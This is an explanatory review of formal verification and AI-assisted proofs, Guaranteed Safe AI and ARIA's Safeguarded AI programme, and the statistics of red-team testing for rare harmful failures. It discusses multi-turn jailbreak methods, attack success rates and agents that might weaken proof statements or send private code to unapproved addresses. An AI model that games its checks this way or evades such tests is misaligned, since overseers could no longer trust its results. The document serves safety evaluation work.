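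Student projects and work on another version of the kernel had already uncovered 16 defects in the code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, but in many cases they could crash the kernel or create a security hole.

Changing a verified kernel can also take a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and re-verification took about a person-year. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, so the same kind of proof for one of them would take enormous effort.

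Later work extended the proofs. For some processor types they now show that seL4 can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, and that the compiled program matches the C code, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. What remains in it is fairly specific. The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* includes:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel;
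- correct hardware, and correct management of its caches;
- no misbehaviour by devices that can write directly to memory;
- for confidentiality, no ways for information to leak other than those in the mathematical model.

The project acknowledges that the last assumption is false, because programs can also pass information through the timing of their operations. The confidentiality proof is still valid for the channels in the model. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only to a kernel running on a single processor core. The company would have to accept that limit to isolate its builds with verified seL4, and would probably run its usual Linux tools in a virtual machine on top of seL4.

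### What proofs cost with AI

AI has sharply reduced the human labour that proofs require. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested this on Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate results) in its core and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to write new ones. The agent proved them all in about 380 hours of model time, with 79% of the lemmas proved on the first attempt.

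The original proofs are public, so they may have been in the model's training data. Kan and colleagues report that the new proofs differ from the originals except in trivial cases. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that had no existing proof in Lean, although similar results existed in another language. A more important limit is that people had already written the lemma statements, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could work out which intermediate results a proof needs.

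In September 2026 Anthropic released a much larger proof, in which AI also worked out the intermediate steps. Dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, broadly following the published human proof. They took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, with only occasional high-level guidance from a researcher. The formal proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The work succeeded once they had a shared map of which statements they had proved and which they still needed.

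Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step and rejects any invalid inference, so people can trust the result without reading the 13 million lines.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, applied the same principle to a computer system. Over five weeks, using consumer AI subscriptions, he directed five long-running agents that produced a large body of formal mathematics and then, in seven days, a verified compiler, a small operating program and a processor design. He reviewed none of the proofs. During a measured period of just under five days near the end, he was actively engaged for about 37 hours, while the agents added 56,951 lines of Lean and used 28 million output tokens. That is about 490 tokens per line, not the 376 the paper states.

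Hickey's project is evidence of what one expert can do, and he claims no more than that. Proof covered less of the hardware than the title may suggest. In the version of the chip he submitted in August, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from designs that Lean had checked, and the rest came from code that agents wrote without such a proof. He withdrew his estimate of how much verification added to the cost because it changed by a factor of 52 between runs.

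Existing systems software remains harder to prove. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set taken from seL4. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving all of seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million in AI model fees, assuming each goal costs $12.60, the average another agent spent per problem. The original proof took 11 person-years, or $1.65 million at an assumed $150,000 per person-year, so on this estimate AI would not clearly have been cheaper. The estimate is sensitive to the price per goal, which the paper is about ways to lower.

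### Choosing and reviewing the specification

Fermat's Last Theorem was unusually easy to specify. Its statement fits on one line, mathematicians agree on what it means, and Anthropic could use a program to confirm that the statement Claude had proved matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. Most software has no agreed statement to compare with. The abstract specification of seL4 alone had 4,900 lines, and someone had to decide that it described the right kernel. Heiser writes that what people expect of a specification is "inherently informal and thus not formally verifiable".

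In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) distinguishes the soundness of a checker from the faithfulness of a formal requirement, which is whether the requirement captures what the engineers meant. Evidence that the checker is sound does not show that the requirement is faithful, and Tan treats an engineer's approval of the requirement as a recorded decision rather than a proof that it is right.

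Some safeguards at least stop an AI from making a proof easier by changing what has to be proved. Kan and colleagues' software rejected any attempt that dropped or altered a lemma or assumed the conclusion as an axiom. Hickey's rules forbade the agents to weaken a statement to make it provable. These measures protect a specification that someone has already chosen.

To make review manageable, Hickey also had the agents write a simpler restatement of each result and a machine-checked proof that the original implies it. The restatement may leave something out, but it cannot be stronger than what the agents proved. His records suggest that such review was needed. During the mathematical part of the project, the checks caught design errors, catalogued under numbers that ran to 256, including statements that did not mean what they appeared to mean. No incorrect proof entered the record.

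AI can also help with specifications. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) describes an agent that wrote and refined specifications for pKVM, the hypervisor in Android. The agent used them to find four previously unknown bugs, some of which could leak or corrupt memory. When a program doesn't match its specification, someone who knows what the program is for still has to decide which is wrong. The retrieval agent's empty rule is harder to notice, because in that case the program matched its specification.

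Proofs that take less work can make a specification easier to test. The seL4 team tested its specification by proving that it implied confidentiality and integrity, properties that people could understand without reading the whole specification. The software company could use a verifier to check whether any run that obeys the address rule sends the contents of the company's private folder to the package registry. The verifier would find such a run, and the company could tighten the rule before deploying the agent, but only if someone thought to check for leaks to the registry.

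## Proofs about effects in the physical world

The PocketFlow and seL4 proofs cover only what software does inside the computer. If an AI system runs a heater or a laboratory machine, its owner also wants to know what happens to the temperature or what the machine makes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to extend proof to such effects, and presents it as a family of strategies for solving the AI safety problem "in general".

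### World model, safety specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions change its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states in the terms of the world model which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which checks the system against the specification and issues a certificate that other people can check.

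Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's outputs to its inputs. Such a proof can show that the system never sets the heater above half power, but proving that the tank never gets hotter than 30°C also requires a description of the heater and the tank. In Seshia and colleagues' terms, this world model is an environment *E* that includes part of the physical world.

A world model takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because its builders often cannot justify a single distribution. They may be unable to predict reliably what a person will do, for instance, so they include every behaviour they cannot rule out, and the specification must hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues call this *nondeterminism*. The specification gives the AI system a value between 0 and 1, such as the lowest probability that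 the tank stays below its limit across everything the model allows. The verifier computes or bounds that value, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

The definition also says the world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification. Moon and Varshney's effect exclusivity is a similar assumption, but they could list the calls a small program makes, and nobody has a comparable list for a laboratory or a city.

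Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Their scale for world models starts with having none and rises through trained black-box simulators, causal models that experts have audited, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. The top level needs no model because its specifications hold in every possible world. They regard only the top three of the verifier scale's eleven levels as strong guarantees, and they place ordinary testing near the bottom.

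### What the probability refers to

Suppose an AI controller runs the heater on a tank that must never exceed 30°C. The world model makes three claims:

- the heater raises the temperature by at most 0.5°C a minute, whatever the controller does;
- the temperature does not rise while the heater is off;
- a thermometer, read once a minute, is never wrong by more than 1°C.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend pairing an AI controller with a monitor and a trustworthy backup. Here, the backup is a few lines of code that switch the heater off for the next minute whenever the reading is above 28.5°C. If the reading is 28.5°C or lower, the true temperature is at most 29.5°C, so a minute later it is at most 30°C. If the reading is higher, the heater is off and the temperature does not rise. A tank that starts at or below 30°C therefore never exceeds it, and the proof uses no information about the AI.

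If the switch can fail, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. Suppose the switch has at most a one-in-a-million chance of sticking each time the backup uses it. The chance that it sticks at least once in 1,000 uses is then at most 0.1%, so the verifier can certify that the tank has at least a 99.9% chance of staying within its limit over those uses.

That figure describes the tank in the model. It leaves out the chance that sunlight warms the real tank while the heater is off. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that allows for such errors. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far, is at most *ε*, then a rule proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million, but only 37% if *ε* is one in a thousand.

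A proof does not supply *ε*, so someone has to estimate it from observations or judgement, and that estimate can easily matter more than the verifier's result. For example, a certificate of 99.9% within a model that has a 1% chance of being wrong supports a real-world claim of 98.9%, and a perfect certificate would raise that only to 99%.

### A DNA synthesiser that refuses sequences

DNA synthesisers build DNA molecules to order, and a malicious user could order one that helps to make a pathogen. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, outlined a safeguard in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A biosafety board draws up a list of approved sequences, and a *gatekeeper* between the AI and the machine lets through only requests on the list. A guarantee for such a machine would combine several kinds of support:

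| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The gatekeeper approves only sequences on the list | Proved, as for other small programs |
| Nothing else can start the synthesis | Proved for a model of the device; assumed for the device itself |
| The machine makes the sequence it receives | Measured, by analysing samples of its output |
| The approved sequences are harmless | Assumed, on the board's judgement |

The proved part closely resembles the coding agent's address rule, with sequences in place of addresses. It looks feasible because it contains almost no biology. However, the machine also rejects every harmless sequence the board has not yet reviewed, which seriously restricts researchers who need new sequences.

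Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a far more ambitious AI "bioengineering agent" that could verify, for any given sequence, that its risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

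Omohundro replied to Hatfield-Dodds that "we certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe. That may be true of an earlier paper he wrote with Max Tegmark, but the 2024 paper's bioengineering agent is such a system. His list of approved sequences avoids the modelling problem by having a board judge the biology, and so narrows the original claim.

Ammann argues that we could guarantee a virus cannot infect people without predicting the course of an illness. We would pair each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus is safe. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution.

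This is a much smaller problem than Dickson's simulated body, and it shows that he overstated what a useful guarantee needs. But the test is conservative only if the list of surface proteins is complete, only interactions between pairs of proteins matter, and the model never misses a real interaction. The test also covers only infection, and Dickson points out that DNA can do harm in other ways, such as by direct insertion into a cell's genome. Ammann acknowledges that her wider plan for biological defence, which builds on this test, is beyond current capabilities.

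### Whether a model can be faithful enough

Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while safety concerns the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check its landing software for bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

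Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that a model can be correct without being exact. "The temperature stays below 50°C" may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A model that allows at least everything the real system can do is a *sound overapproximation*, and proofs about it carry over to the real system, as they do with bound propagation.

The reply answers the objection that models are always simplified, but it does not establish that any particular model is sound. A network's weights define its function exactly, so a mathematician can prove that the bounds contain it. Only experiments can support the same claim about a tank or a cell, and they cover a limited range of conditions. In Ammann's own example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simplification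 was good enough for the robot to win some matches against people, but as she notes, it had no certified limit on its error.

Making a model more cautious also makes it less useful. If the tank model allowed for any amount of outside heat, it would certainly be sound, but no controller could pass verification. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build models that are both sound and tight enough to prove something worthwhile. People are the hardest case. If a model allows them to do anything, it can't be used to prove that they stay unharmed, because they could hurt themselves whatever the AI does.

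Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate world models should be possible too, because such an AI would need accurate knowledge of the world. But a safety proof needs a more complete model than a plan does. A plan can succeed if the world follows one expected course, and the planner can adjust along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every course that could lead to harm, including ones that no planner would consider.

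*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) similarly distinguishes prediction from assurance. A driving model may learn from data that poor visibility goes with more collisions. To support a safety claim, engineers also need to know what happens when visibility drops or a sensor degrades during a drive, and whether the car is still within the conditions they assumed. Models trained to predict usually do not represent those assumptions explicitly.

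Ammann's second line of defence is a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches control to a backup when they disagree. The tank's guarantee was conditional from the start and depends on the monitor, so Hatfield-Dodds, who likes monitors, goes too far in remarking that they would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Still, a monitor helps only if it detects the discrepancy in time and the backup works under the conditions that made the model wrong. For example, switching off the heater may not be enough if sunlight is heating the tank.

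### Measuring the starting conditions

Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. Dickson considers collecting that data unrealistic for most serious threats. A multi-year project at Google mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so he sees no prospect of measuring a whole person well enough to start a simulation.

Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete measurements. The tank example supports her, because the proof needs only one temperature, accurate to within a degree. A less accurate thermometer would force the backup to act earlier, but her reply largely answers the objection for engineered systems with good sensors. It is weaker where nobody knows which few quantities are enough. Ammann says that the approach suits well-understood domains that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains.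 She does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because language is too open a domain, or to work where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. Those limits are sensible, but they exclude much of the problem the 2024 paper was meant to solve.

Dickson also expects any guarantees to be short-lived. Ammann has a good answer to this, which is that a verifier can show that the AI will not, in the next few steps, take the system to a state from which the backup could not recover it, and can repeat the check as the system runs. The tank proof, for example, covers only one minute ahead, but its guarantee holds indefinitely. This works only if a safe backup exists. A heater can switch off, but as Dalrymple and colleagues note, a moving car's controller cannot, so the manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe stop needs its own proof.

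### Tying the proof to a working device

Anyone can recheck a mathematical proof, but Dickson asks how a buyer would know that it describes the machine in front of them, which might have a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect. He concludes that guarantees about physical devices need intensive and continuous inspection. Inspectors would need access to designs and source code, which he thinks AI companies are unlikely to grant and which would create new security risks.

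Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, backed by special hardware, to show that a certificate belongs to a particular system and that nobody has changed it. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's secret keys. These measures partly answer the question of identity, although Ammann adds that users must be able to trust the hardware too. They do little about wear, since a valid signature on the tank's control program is no evidence that the thermometer is still accurate to within a degree or that the switch still opens. Dickson's objection stands on this point, because someone still has to recalibrate the thermometer and test the switch.

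### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest project to come out of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, backs with £59 million. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. David Dalrymple was its first director, and Ammann has since taken over.

The first version of the programme's thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers. According to the second version, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), AI has advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by giving AI agents the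 tools to produce verified software, hardware and control systems much faster and at much larger scale. A gatekeeper restrains only the systems whose operators choose to install it, and the original plan relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

ARIA (2025) has changed its funding accordingly. It had planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant for all the programme's machine-learning research, but it cancelled that part and put the money into tools. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that involve physical systems, while letting first-round projects finish. A new call, open until 1 July 2026, invited teams to verify security-critical components or to attack them as a test. Physical applications such as energy grids remain a later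 goal, and ARIA is looking for uses that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

The planned tools include a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks. They also include a database that can reject entries that lack a valid proof, and ways for people to review specifications that AI agents help write. Ammann also wants the tools to support *neural certificates*, in which a trained network supplies the key step of a proof.

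One kind of certificate assigns a non-negative danger score to every state of a system. Suppose the starting state scores 1, every unsafe state scores at least 1,000, and the expected score never rises from one step to the next under anything the world model allows. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most one in 1,000. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with £1, never goes into debt and never gets favourable odds has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever holding £1,000. Finding a suitable score for a power grid may be very hard, but an AI can search for one, and checking the result is much easier.

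Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models of the world. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem bears out the first half of this prediction. Lean catches any mistake in a proof, but a mistake in an AI-written world model may go unnoticed until the real system behaves differently. The programme therefore calls for people to keep auditing the models and specifications. Its thesis also lists as an open problem how outsiders can be sure that a proof applies to the system in question, which was Dickson's point about devices.

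Neither the thesis nor ARIA's page reports a completed guarantee for a physical system, with or without a failure probability. In the physical project that ARIA features most prominently, the team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising applications. The thesis cites HACMS, an earlier American programme, as evidence that the approach can work. In HACMS, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, though this result concerned the security of the helicopter's software and not the safety of its flight.

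## How much a test result can show about rare failures

Estimating the tank's *ε*, the chance at each step that its world model is wrong, requires running the system and counting the errors. Most questions about a language model have to be answered the same way, including how often a coding agent tries to send private code to an unapproved address. If the behaviour is rare, the count will often be zero, and what a zero shows depends on the number of trials.

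### The upper limit after a clean test

Suppose the software company runs its agent on *n* test tasks and records no failures. If the harm rate is *p* and the trials are independent, each task passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the harm rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

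This is close to 3/*n* for all but very small tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this *rule of three* in a medical journal in 1983.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. This means that if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would finish without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The probability that it is below 0.99% is not necessarily 95%, because that depends on what one believed before the test.

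Suppose a vendor's agents carry out a million tasks a day. A harm rate of 0.99% would produce about 9,900 failures a day, and 300 clean trials cannot rule it out. To lower the upper limit on the harm rate to one in a million, the vendor would need about three million clean trials, and a rate at that limit would still produce one failure a day on average. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day, so a million tasks is not an extreme figure.

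*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which the experimenters set a tool to fail at random at known rates. At each of the three lowest rates (one in 1,000, one in 2,000 and one in 10,000), they ran 30 groups of 50 trials, and none of the 90 groups contained a failure. Even at one in 1,000, a group of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failures. On a graph, the empty groups looked the same as an effect that had really fallen to zero.

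### How far a clean result should change an opinion

A decision-maker cannot tell from an upper limit how much safer to consider the model after the test. Kaur (2026) works this out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model is unsafe, with harm rate *p*, with the hypothesis that it is acceptable, with a lower rate *rp*. The examples use *r* = 0.5 because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim.

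The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For a clean result it is

Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of such prompts and a safe model on 0.5%, the unsafe model is 0.073 times as likely as the safe one to pass all 520. After a clean result, someone who began at even odds should put the probability that the model is unsafe at about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. A clean result shows less when failures are rarer, because an unsafe model would probably pass too.

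Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of trials needed to reach a required ratio *τ*:

*n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln *τ* / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

Kaur derives *τ* from how bad each wrong decision would be. A regulator might consider it 100 times worse to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one. If that regulator starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, it should approve release only if those odds fall to one in 100, so *τ* is 0.01. The test then needs 915 clean trials if *p* is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

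Kaur's two theorems follow from this formula and a budget. If the tester can afford at most *N* independent trials, then a clean result can reach the required ratio only for harm rates above roughly

*p*_min ≈ −ln *τ* / [*N*(1 − *r*)]

That rate is the lowest at which a feasible number of trials is enough, and varying the prompts does not lower it. For *N* = 100,000 and a requirement that the odds only halve, it is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular category of harm, such as help with biological weapons, occurs less often than this, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. For a category that does, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other evidence.

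The algebra is sound, but the limit on what testing can show about rare failures depends on the testing budget. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 prompts, more than three million replies per model, from five fairly small models. An hour-long agent task takes far more compute than a short reply, and 100,000 trials of such a task may be an optimistic upper limit.

Changing what counts as a failure also changes how much a test can show. The software company could count every attempt to contact an unapproved address, including attempts that the framework blocks. Attempts are more common than leaks, so fewer trials can provide useful evidence about them. But the company would then need a separate reason to think that a model that rarely attempts such contact will rarely succeed.

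### When a single failure counts for more

The same formula shows how to weigh one failure in *n* trials. A failure is 1/*r* times as likely if the model is unsafe, while the other *n* − 1 trials count as before:

Λ₁ = (1/*r*) × [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^(*n* − 1)

For AdvBench's 520 prompts and *r* = 0.5, Kaur's formulas give these results for someone who starts at even odds:

| Harm rate if unsafe / if acceptable | Failures expected if unsafe / if acceptable | Probability of unsafe after no failures | Probability of unsafe after one failure |
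|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 0.5% | 5.2 / 2.6 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% / 0.25% | 2.6 / 1.3 | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% / 0.05% | 0.52 / 0.26 | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% / 0.005% | 0.05 / 0.03 | 49% | 66% |

For small *p*, a clean result changes the logarithm of the odds by about −*np*(1 − *r*), and a single failure changes it by ln(1/*r*) − *np*(1 − *r*). The two changes are equal in size and opposite in direction when

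*p* = ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)]

For 520 prompts, that rate is 0.13%, or about one in 750. Below it, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and above it the reverse is true. In Kaur's example of a 1% rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure.

In that example, an unsafe model with a 1% failure rate should have failed about five times, so a single failure is evidence that the model is acceptable, as the first row of the table shows. Kaur notes that a single failure favours neither hypothesis when the unsafe model's failure rate is twice the crossing rate, and favours the acceptable hypothesis when it is higher. For a test of this size, a single failure counts against the model but is weaker evidence than a clean result only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

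When the question is whether a model can do something at all, rather than how often it does it, a reproduced failure is far more informative than a clean result. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, finding the behaviour multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by up to 20. A clean result barely changes those odds if a capable model would seldom show the behaviour during the test.

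### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. A model with a harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same assurance takes nearly 3,000 prompts, more than any of the suites contains. A model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts in the AdvBench suite 59% of the time and all 313 in StrongREJECT 73% of the time. At a rate of one in 100,000, a test would need about 300,000 prompts, some 140 times the size of the largest suite.

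Comparing two models takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Kaur simulated tests comparing a model with a 1% harm rate to one with a 0.5% rate. The chance of detecting the difference was 23% with AdvBench, 19% with the 400 prompts of HarmBench and 59% with the largest suite. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. For a harm with a rate of 8%, half the suites were large enough.

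In effect, the audit compares only sample sizes, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to every suite. One of the suites, XSTest, consists of safe prompts and measures whether a model refuses too much, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur acknowledges both points. The audit supports the conclusion that suites of a few hundred prompts cannot settle questions about rare harms, but it does not rank the suites.

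When a test finds no failures, the developer can at least report the upper limit on the failure rate that the test supports, which is 0.57% for 520 prompts. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### Why an attack success rate is not enough

Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, the fraction of attacks that produce harmful behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure depends on the choice of attacks, the definition of success and how testers combine repeated attempts. If an attack works on 1% of tries, it has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries, so testers could report a success rate of 1% or 63% for the same attack.

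Even a carefully measured failure rate doesn't show how much a clean test result should lower the probability that a model is unsafe. That depends on how likely the test was to find harm in an unsafe model compared with an acceptable one. Suppose a red-team campaign would elicit harm from an unsafe model with probability 0.9 and from an acceptable one with probability 0.1. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or one ninth, and even odds become a 10% probability that the model is unsafe. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide the same evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%.

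Now suppose the campaign would still succeed against an unsafe model with probability 0.9, but would also succeed against an acceptable one with probability 0.85. If it finds nothing, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls only from 50% to 40%. Five clean campaigns of this kind provide slightly less evidence than one clean campaign of the earlier, more discriminating kind. A success would also provide almost no evidence, since it raises the probability from 50% to only 51%, compared with 90% for the earlier campaign.

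These probabilities are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure the rate against unsafe models, testers need a reference model that they know has the harmful capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds against them. The rate against acceptable models is even harder to measure, because testers must first know that a model is acceptable.

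### Prompts that fail together

The formulas so far assume that trials are independent. But evaluators often write a few dozen templates and produce many variants of each, and a model that mishandles one variant is likely to mishandle the others. The test then provides less information than the same number of independent prompts would.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a *clustered standard error* for such tests. A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if one repeated the test with a new sample of prompts. Take a test with 40 templates and 10 variants of each, so 400 prompts, and suppose the model fails 20 of them, or 5%. Treating the prompts as independent gives a standard error of

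√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 1.1 percentage points

But suppose the 20 failures all came from four templates, with five failures in each. The clustered calculation works on whole templates:

1. At the average rate, each template would have 0.5 failures.
2. Four templates exceeded this by 4.5, and the other 36 fell short by 0.5.
3. The squares of these differences add up to 4 × 20.25 + 36 × 0.25 = 90.
4. The standard error is √90 / 400, or 2.4 percentage points.

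The approximate 95% interval for the harm rate widens from 2.9–7.1% to 0.4–9.6%. The test is as precise as one with about 84 independent prompts. If the failures had consisted of every prompt from two templates, it would be as precise as one with 40 independent prompts.

Miller compared the two calculations for Anthropic models on three tests of reading and mathematics. The clustered standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times as large as the ordinary ones, and the largest ratio was on a test that asks many questions about each passage.

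For planning, Kaur uses a shortcut that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Standard errors of this kind rely on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and the example has only 40 independent templates. The formula also breaks down when no prompt fails, because every result then equals the average and the standard error is zero. Such a test also gives no information about how strongly failures cluster, so a cautious tester can calculate the upper limit on the failure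 rate both with and without clustering. For 400 prompts from 40 templates with no failures, the 95% upper limit is 0.75% if the prompts are independent, and 7.2% if the variants of a template always pass or fail together.

Repeated replies to the same prompt form clusters too. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, so the rate per response, which matters more to users, is unknown.

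Angell and colleagues show how much results from one reply per prompt can differ from results from many. When they took one reply per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of their 313 harmful requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one reply was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%. An automatic judge scored the replies, and with this many samples even a very low error rate matters. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests, even if the model never replied harmfully.

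### Confidence intervals for whole conversations

In a conversation, each reply depends on what came before, so replies are not independent trials. One way to handle this is to set a lower bound on the chance of a safe reply at each turn and multiply these bounds together. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that the resulting bound shrinks exponentially with the length of the conversation. If every reply is at least 99% likely to be safe, the lower bound on the chance that 50 replies are all safe is 61%.

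In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) instead count a whole conversation as one trial. Their method, C³LLM, starts with a harmful request and 100 related, milder questions. It links questions with similar meanings and draws random sequences of questions. Some versions follow the links, steer towards the harmful topic or adapt when the model refuses. Wang and colleagues used 68 harmful requests, sampled 50 conversations for each request in each version, and had GPT-4o judge whether the model gave a catastrophic answer. They calculated 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact for any number of failures, including zero.

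The table gives the median interval for the version that produced the highest rates for each model:

| Model | Chemical and biological requests | Cybercrime requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3–16.5% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 21.2–48.8% | 43.2–71.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 55.4–82.1% | 65.2–89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 72.1–93.5% |

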